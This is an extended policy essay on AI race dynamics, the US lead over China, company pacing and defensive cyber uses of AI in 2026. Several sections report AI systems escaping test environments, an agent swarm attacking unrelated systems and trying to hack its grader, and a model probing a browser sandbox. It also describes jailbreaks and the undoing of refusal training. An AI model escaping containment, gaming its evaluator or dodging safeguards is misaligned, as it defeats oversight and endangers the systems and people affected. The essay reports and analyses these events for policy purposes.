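- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but unconditional racing cannot.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so restraint becomes possible at half the level of danger. A government could speed up safety research by funding it, whoever is ahead in the race.

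Rivalry also has a different effect here. A higher β lowers the first boundary and makes restraint easier, because each company's progress cancels out more of the other's gains when both race. This effect depends on each company seeing quickly what the other is doing.

If a company can hide its best systems for a time L, it can race in secret and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, where g is the restrained pace of development as a fraction of full speed. With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives the company a lead of three months of full-speed progress. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough.

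This nearly reverses the older warning about too much information. In a single race to a finish line, learning that a rival is close can make both sides reckless. But when the competition continues, each side needs to see what the other is doing before it can safely hold back. American and Chinese developers both keep some of their best models private, so too little information is probably the more pressing problem, unless one last breakthrough would decide the competition.

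### Several companies in the leading country

Most of these models treat a country as one player. Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out domestic politics, including a president's wish to show results before the next election. It also leaves out competition between companies, which changes the Δ/e calculation. Suppose an American company has a lead of 0.3 over its Chinese rival, whose enmity is 0.5, and a lead of only 0.05 over another American company, whose enmity is 0.2. It could choose a safety level of 0.6 if it faced only the Chinese rival, but competition with the other American company limits it to 0.25, even if its lead over the Chinese rival grows.

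Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this domestic race in more detail. Three companies decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, while safety knowledge builds up over time. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three together, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%.

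Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the totals are not predictions, and the comparison between policies is more useful. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Making every company spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the risk to 53.6%, still far above the risk under a common speed limit.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, it therefore doesn't slow the race, although the audits could still lower the risk if they led to more safety work.

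In the model, if all three companies published their discoveries at once, they would slow to the safer pace, because none could get ahead. This is a problem for anyone who wants to guard a lead, because in reality the discoveries would also reach China, which Gan does not count as a drawback. A binding American rule would slow the domestic race without revealing discoveries, but it would use up some of the lead over China, which is how Amodei wants the lead to be used.

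### When safety costs little speed

In the original model, each increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount. Later models often keep some version of this assumption. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), for example, makes the safe choice slower and more expensive in every round. A commenter in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong paper, objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to work well in the real world. A company that can't stop its AI from deleting customers' files, for instance, will struggle to sell it.

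To include this in the model, let k be the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, so that its score is c − ks. The follower must then accept a safety level of s − Δ/k to win, and the leader can maintain a safety level of s = Δ/(ke). In the first example, with Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Doubling the lead would raise safety by the same amount, but halving k gives the follower no new reason for hostility.

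Once k falls to 0.4 in this example, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead, so a longer lead would not make it any safer. k may already be that low for routine testing, as Astral Codex Ten's estimate suggests, but not for a six-month pause.

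## Whether the leaders have used their lead for safety

Supporters of an American lead say it gives the United States time to be careful. The years 2025 and 2026 are a partial test of this, since the United States was ahead of China throughout. Its leading AI companies slowed down a little in the autumn of 2026, after some of their models had broken out of tests and attacked real computer systems. The federal government resisted binding rules on the companies, and President Trump gave competition with China as a reason.

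### A country's lead and a company's lead

The American lead over China belongs to whichever American company is ahead, and that company also has American rivals. These companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A pause can therefore set a company back much more than it sets back the country, or the other way round.

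Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B and six months ahead of the best Chinese lab. All three progress at the same steady pace unless they pause.

| | A's position against B | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 2 months ahead | 6 months |
| A alone pauses for 3 months | 1 month behind | 4 months |
| A and B both pause for 3 months | 2 months ahead | 3 months |

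If A pauses alone, B overtakes it, but the United States loses only two months of its lead, however long A waits. If both pause, A keeps its place and the United States loses three months. A longer lead over China would not help a company that is considering pausing alone, because its main worry is its American rivals. It would help a government that is considering making every company pause, because the government has to worry about China.

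### Why loss of control starts with the leader

Loss of control will probably happen first in the leading country, and some early examples occurred there in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

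The more serious case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring its performance.

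Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a personal forecast about a competitor's accident, and he doesn't show how he reached it. But he says similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, which he had no commercial reason to disclose.

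A longer lead over China would not have prevented any of this. The leader reaches each new level of ability first, so it can't learn from others' accidents the way a follower can. Supporters of a lead can answer that somebody has to go first, and that it had better be companies that admit their failures in public, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. However, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

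In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that AI strong enough to give a country overwhelming power might not stay under that country's control. The worry counts against Aschenbrenner's plan, but less against a plan to stay only a few months ahead with systems that developers can still manage.

### The argument of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Huamani, Coxon thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

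Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic lacked a clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI and had dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks.

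Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation. He was worried about the Hugging Face incident. He was also worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He wanted companies to slow down rather than stop training, so that they had enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

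Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought researchers would have little use for the time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

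His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
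3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and anyone can verify compliance.

China is the hardest part of Amodei's AI slowdown plan. He rejects a complete stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, a position Beijing compared to a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

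Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But in the example above, a joint American pause of three months would shorten that lead by three months unless something else delayed China by as much. He presumably expects export controls to do this, but he can't count on them, because past controls have had limited effect.

His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him on the same day. Altman promised to give independent evaluators similar access, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Musk's whole answer was "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Neither reply included a limit on speed, the part of the plan that would make a company lose its position if its rivals didn't follow.

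Trump rejected the idea while visiting Ireland. Grech reports that he thought pacing would hand China a competitive advantage. On September 14 he called the concern a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI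 and Google violated antitrust laws*).

Amodei had expected trouble with competition law and had asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Altman thought companies could begin without one. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against joint limits on speed, so a joint pause probably needs the government's help.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. In the example, a joint pause leaves A two months ahead of B, so the leading company has a commercial reason to favor one. This is a reason for someone other than A to set the rules, and Amodei now asks Congress to do so.

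### The White House accord

The administration replied on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan models as having no effect on speed. It is one page long. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and mentions future "laws or regulations" without proposing any. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary.

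Participants disagreed about what the accord had achieved. David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, announced that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said at the White House that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". Amodei thinks they sometimes conflict at the current pace. Nvidia sells chips to companies in the race and would probably get fewer orders if it slowed.

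The accord supports outside evaluation, which is roughly Amodei's first step, but it leaves out the limits on progress in his second.

### What the companies have held back

Of the leading AI companies, Anthropic has publicly done the most for safety. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no safety incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

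The company also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones until it had improved its classifiers, the programs that detect attempted misuse. Constantin reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

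OpenAI has also held back. In late September its agents escaped from a secure test environment again and it paused training for the second time, Fortune reported. Altman also said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

The companies gave something up to take these steps, so the steps are better evidence than promises. They also took them with a much shorter national lead than Amodei had in mind in 2025, when he imagined using six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it, for safety. When he announced the six-week delay, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one, so the delay equaled nearly half that gap. Evidently a company can exercise some caution without being two years ahead of China. But the comparison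 slightly overstates Anthropic's caution, because the company delayed only one stage of work on one generation of models while other work continued.

The lead doesn't seem to have caused the new caution either. The measured gap with China showed no clear trend between 2024 and 2026, but the companies changed their behaviour within a few months. The escapes, faster self-improvement and public alarm explain the timing much better.

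Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times reports that Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He calls the shorter period an experiment and may extend it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He compares the situation to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the safe thing is to stop the car. He supposes that AI needs six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, six of them would add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

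So Amodei's own recommendation fits the purpose, but Anthropic's commitment doesn't. The most likely reason is domestic competition. A 90-day wait could use up a company's entire lead over its American rivals, and the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy. It went public in November, and its share price had briefly fallen below the initial $83.

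Self-improvement also makes each month of a lead less useful for safety. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double speed, a company would have to wait six months of every year to return to its earlier pace. Anthropic's delay is about a quarter of that. Researchers may also use AI to speed up safety research, which would reduce the extra time they need, but Amodei evidently doesn't think safety research is keeping up.

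In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

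Keeping such a model private costs the company sales and protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. The models that escaped in the summer did so during tests inside the companies, before anyone had to decide whether to release them. A company can also use a private model to build the next one. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. On this evidence, the leaders are using some of their lead to delay sales, but they have already trained systems that their own staff are unsure they can control.

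### What governments have done with the lead

In 2025, when the United States was ahead in AI, supporters of light regulation tried to stop individual states from regulating it, with no federal law to replace the state rules. Mowshowitz (2026) calls this attempt absurd in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and Amodei publicly opposed it at the time. The administration's position was still much the same in September 2026, when the United States was again ahead and Trump answered a proposal to slow down by talking about China.

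The US government can act quickly when it sees a specific danger. Its June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 interrupted access to two of the best American models for 18 days at most, which is short compared with a lead of several months. But the order targeted foreign users and didn't require Anthropic to show that it could control its own systems, so it is a weak precedent for the caution Amodei wants.

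States have done more to make safety work compulsory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it covers. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

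Legislators in these states didn't wait for a lead of one or two years, which supports the view that a country doesn't need such a lead before it requires transparency and auditing. Their laws would help outsiders discover that a company was taking too many risks, but they don't determine how fast the company may develop AI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law that would use the American lead for safety. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI self-improvement and the overall pace of frontier development. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz supports this approach and agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, wanted to go further and said in September that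 he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

A slower pace would also give governments time to prepare. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Leicht and Singer warn that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026).

### What a longer lead might change

The United States was roughly three to nine months ahead throughout this period. Nobody has seen how companies or governments behave with a lead of 12 or 24 months, so the record can't refute Anthropic's argument for a lead that long. It does show that the size of the lead isn't the only thing that matters, because companies became more careful without a longer lead, while the federal government stayed reluctant despite the existing one.

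A longer lead might make Washington more willing to regulate if officials sincerely fear being overtaken. It would make little difference if they want dominance for its own sake, or mainly use China as a convenient argument against rules they already dislike. One way to tell would be to ask them how far ahead the country must be before they would accept binding limits. An official who gave a figure would make the case for a lead much more credible, but Trump's remarks in September, as Grech reports them, don't include one.

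Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best when Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei accepts that it can to some extent. If so, the safety benefit of being first may be smaller than the risk of speeding up everyone else.

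A longer national lead would be most useful if a law bound all the American companies. In the earlier example, if the United States were 24 months ahead of China instead of six, a joint three-month pause would still leave it 21 months ahead. But if company A paused alone, it would still fall a month behind company B.

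## How much time a lead gives defenders against misuse

A lead protects people from criminals, terrorists and hostile hackers only if defenders get a new AI ability first and finish their work before that ability spreads. In 2026 defenders had a head start of just under five months with AI that finds and exploits software flaws. Some large companies used that time very well, but the volunteers who maintain much of the internet's shared code could not keep up. Five months would probably achieve much less against a biological attack.

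### Who received Mythos Preview early

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

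The model soon found flaws that people had missed for decades. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both.

Starting with the makers of widely used software was sensible, because one fix to Linux or Windows can protect a huge number of people. But a hospital benefits only once the fix is installed on its own machines.

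The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on foreign access also worked against this plan by taking Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, away from defenders as well as possible attackers. When the government relented, Anthropic first restored access for a set of American organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Foreign defenders waited longer, although they protect much of the same software.

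### What defenders repaired

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the best results that outsiders can check. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in one version of Firefox, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Two versions later, Mythos Preview led to 271. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The company fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

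Few of these flaws alone would have let an attacker take over a computer. Firefox runs websites in a "sandbox", which limits the damage a malicious page can do, so attackers usually have to combine several flaws. Mozilla also saw the model repeatedly try to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla's engineers had already closed by changing the browser's design. Such a change blocks a whole class of attacks and keeps working after attackers get better models.

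Mozilla concludes that the flaws in its software are finite and that defenders can now find them all. If so, a head start has lasting value, because most repaired flaws stay repaired. But developers keep writing new code, and Mozilla warns that AI could make software too complex for people to understand.

The totals for Glasswing are much larger but harder to judge. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners have repaired.

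### What stayed unrepaired

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, gives a clearer picture. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find there. On November 2 it showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
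| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had told them about. The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reports, and the rest went to maintainers unchecked. So about 4,100 confirmed findings had not reached maintainers, though some of these may duplicate flaws already known.

Human work limits how fast flaws are patched. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Companies with paid engineers patched faster. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they owned.

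Some security specialists doubt that the project has achieved much. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it would not explain. VulnCheck (2026), in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and 1,654 duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity.

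The criticism of the severity ratings is convincing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The criticism of the total number of flaws is weaker, because flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in the public ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

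VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that most of the flaws weren't dangerous, or equally that the project worked, since developers normally try to repair a flaw before publishing it.

### How soon others caught up

OpenAI, an American company, was the first to reach a level of cyber ability similar to Mythos Preview's, with GPT-5.5. AISI tested both models in April 2026 and found that they had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. OpenAI could still monitor how people used its model and cut off anyone who misused it, so defenders still had a head start.

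By June, users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could bypass the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep such abilities from malicious people. His conclusion was probably a little premature, because in AISI's tests GLM-5.2 only matched closed models from the previous November and February.

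On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai gave security partners early access and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks.

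If Z.ai kept to that schedule, defenders had about 20 weeks between the start of Glasswing and the day anyone could download GLM-5.3. That is consistent with most estimates, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

### What a few months are worth

A simple example shows how the length of a lead affects the number of flaws that attackers can still use. Suppose defenders find all the flaws in the first month, and the unrepaired share then halves every two months. If attackers catch up after L months, defenders have had L − 1 months for repairs, so:

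share still open = ½^((L − 1) ÷ 2)

A six-month lead leaves ½^2.5, or about 18%, of the flaws open. A three-month lead leaves 50%. The result depends just as much on how fast defenders work:

| Time for the unrepaired share to halve | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 months | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 6 months | 79% | 56% | 28% |

Mozilla probably belongs in the top row. Open-source projects as a whole are slower than the middle row. According to Garrity's figures, maintainers had received about 2,300 reports by early September. If the unrepaired share halved every two months, they would have fixed more than 1,000 by the start of November, even if they had fixed none before September. Anthropic knew of only 629 fixes, including those for newer reports. The true number is higher because some maintainers make repairs without announcing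 them, and fewer fixes were needed because some reports were duplicates or mistakes. Even so, two months looks too optimistic.

Faster repairs can therefore help defenders about as much as a longer lead. With a six-month lead, cutting the halving time from six months to three would reduce the share still open from 56% to 31%. Doubling the lead to a year without speeding up repairs would reduce it to 28%. Paying more people to maintain open-source software would also be much easier than holding China back for another six months. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

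Even a small share of unrepaired flaws can be dangerous, because attackers may need only one or two. If 18% of the 33,000 serious flaws in the Glasswing total were still open, attackers would have nearly 6,000 to choose from.

### When defenders have only days

A fix can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so people can read a fix before the finished update reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from a victim. Mozilla had already found and repaired these flaws, but its users were exposed until the update arrived. A longer lead over China would have helped only by delaying GLM-5.3, whereas faster updates would help against every attacker.

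In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, caused a similar rush on a much larger scale. Security researchers found the flaws with the help of American AI models, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes. News of the flaws had leaked early, and several large organisations restricted access to their sites while they installed the fixes. SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation in the first few days.

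Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more cases in which several organisations must coordinate a repair, because researchers are now using AI to examine the same basic code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says AI's cyber risks began to materialise with that month's run of serious flaws. He also thinks overworked emergency teams are a sign that the system is working. He may be right, but the outcome of the PHP case depended on how quickly website owners acted over a few days. A national lead of several months probably made little difference by then.

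Defenders also have to start preparing again when models gain new abilities. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The test doesn't show that they could do the same to a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. But AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in.

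If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, anyone might be able to download a similar model by the middle of 2027. AISI warns that past gaps may not predict how soon open models will match the recent advances. Even so, defenders could face stronger attackers while thousands of flaws from the first round remain unfixed.

### Why biology is different

A vaccine takes much longer to develop and deploy than a software patch. Once scientists know which virus they face, they still have to design a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and give it to a large part of the population. The first Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally quick, but they took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which is longer than any recent estimate of the American lead.

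Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment. But a malicious buyer could still use a supplier that doesn't screen, so governments may have to require screening by law and persuade other countries to do the same. Stockpiles need budgets and factories. A few extra months would help only if this work were already well advanced.

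None of this work requires a frontier model, and a government can begin it before any AI is good enough to help a terrorist. For biology, starting a year earlier is likely to do more good than extending a lead over China by three months.

It is uncertain how much AI currently adds to the biological danger. RAND found that language models could give laboratory advice, but this is only part of what an attacker needs. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

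The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about terrorism in general, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and a terrorist group might recruit someone with training, who could make better use of AI's advice.

The models in the trial are also old now. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1 brought further gains in biology, and it limits access to Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations. The need for practical skill probably still slows attackers, which gives defenders some time regardless of which country leads.

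### Safeguards on models anyone can download

Safeguards matter most once a dangerous ability has spread. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests that used one common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get around a model's training to refuse, compared with 8% for American models. These rates don't show how often the models comply with malicious requests made in plain words, and the DeepSeek model dates from May 2025.

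Later tests of Chinese open-weight models are not much more reassuring. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. One long simulated attack using V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

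Developers who keep their weights private have more ways to prevent misuse. In October 2026, Anthropic divided security professionals into three groups with different levels of access. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for professionals approved only for defensive work. For professionals permitted to test systems by attacking them, it blocked none and completed 34. The developer can also remove a customer's access.

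These controls can be bypassed. Chinese state-sponsored hackers got past Claude's safeguards in 2025 by manipulating it, and the June 2026 alarm over Mythos began with another way around the safeguards. Anthropic could respond in both cases, but the developer of an open-weight model could not. AISI notes that anyone with a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

An American open-weight model that complied with only 8% of malicious requests at release might therefore comply with nearly all of them after a little retraining. For this kind of misuse, whether a model is open or closed matters more than whether it is Chinese or American.

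Closed models can hinder defenders too. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, American frontier models refused to help, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. For defenders outside Anthropic's list of approved organisations, a downloadable model may be the best one available.

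### Other countries publish models as well

Companies outside China also release open-weight models. Amazon released its Ergo model in December 2026, and The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral had published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Criminals can use whichever capable model appears first.

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer criminals would wait if Chinese developers published nothing. The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier and the best American one was 177 days behind, so the extra wait might be 12 weeks. If the unrepaired share of flaws halved every two months, it would fall from about 49% to 19% over those 12 weeks. If it halved every six months, it would fall only from about 79% to 57%.

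That benefit is real and is probably the best argument for treating a lead over China as protection against criminals. But the benefit depends on American and European companies not publishing stronger models sooner if their Chinese competitors disappeared, and the US government encourages American companies to publish open-weight models. Export controls might also slow Chinese developers without stopping them from publishing what they build.

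A direct limit on publishing models with dangerous abilities would cover all these developers if enough governments adopted it. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. Some Chinese developers have already held back a little. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to allow time for testing, and Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write software attacks before publishing it.

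## Whether a bid for dominance makes conflict more likely

Trying to dominate AI could make the United States so strong that nobody dares to attack it, or it could frighten China into attacking before the attempt succeeds. No country has been far enough ahead in AI to test either prediction, so both sides of the debate argue largely from the history of nuclear weapons.

### Why AI sharpens the security dilemma

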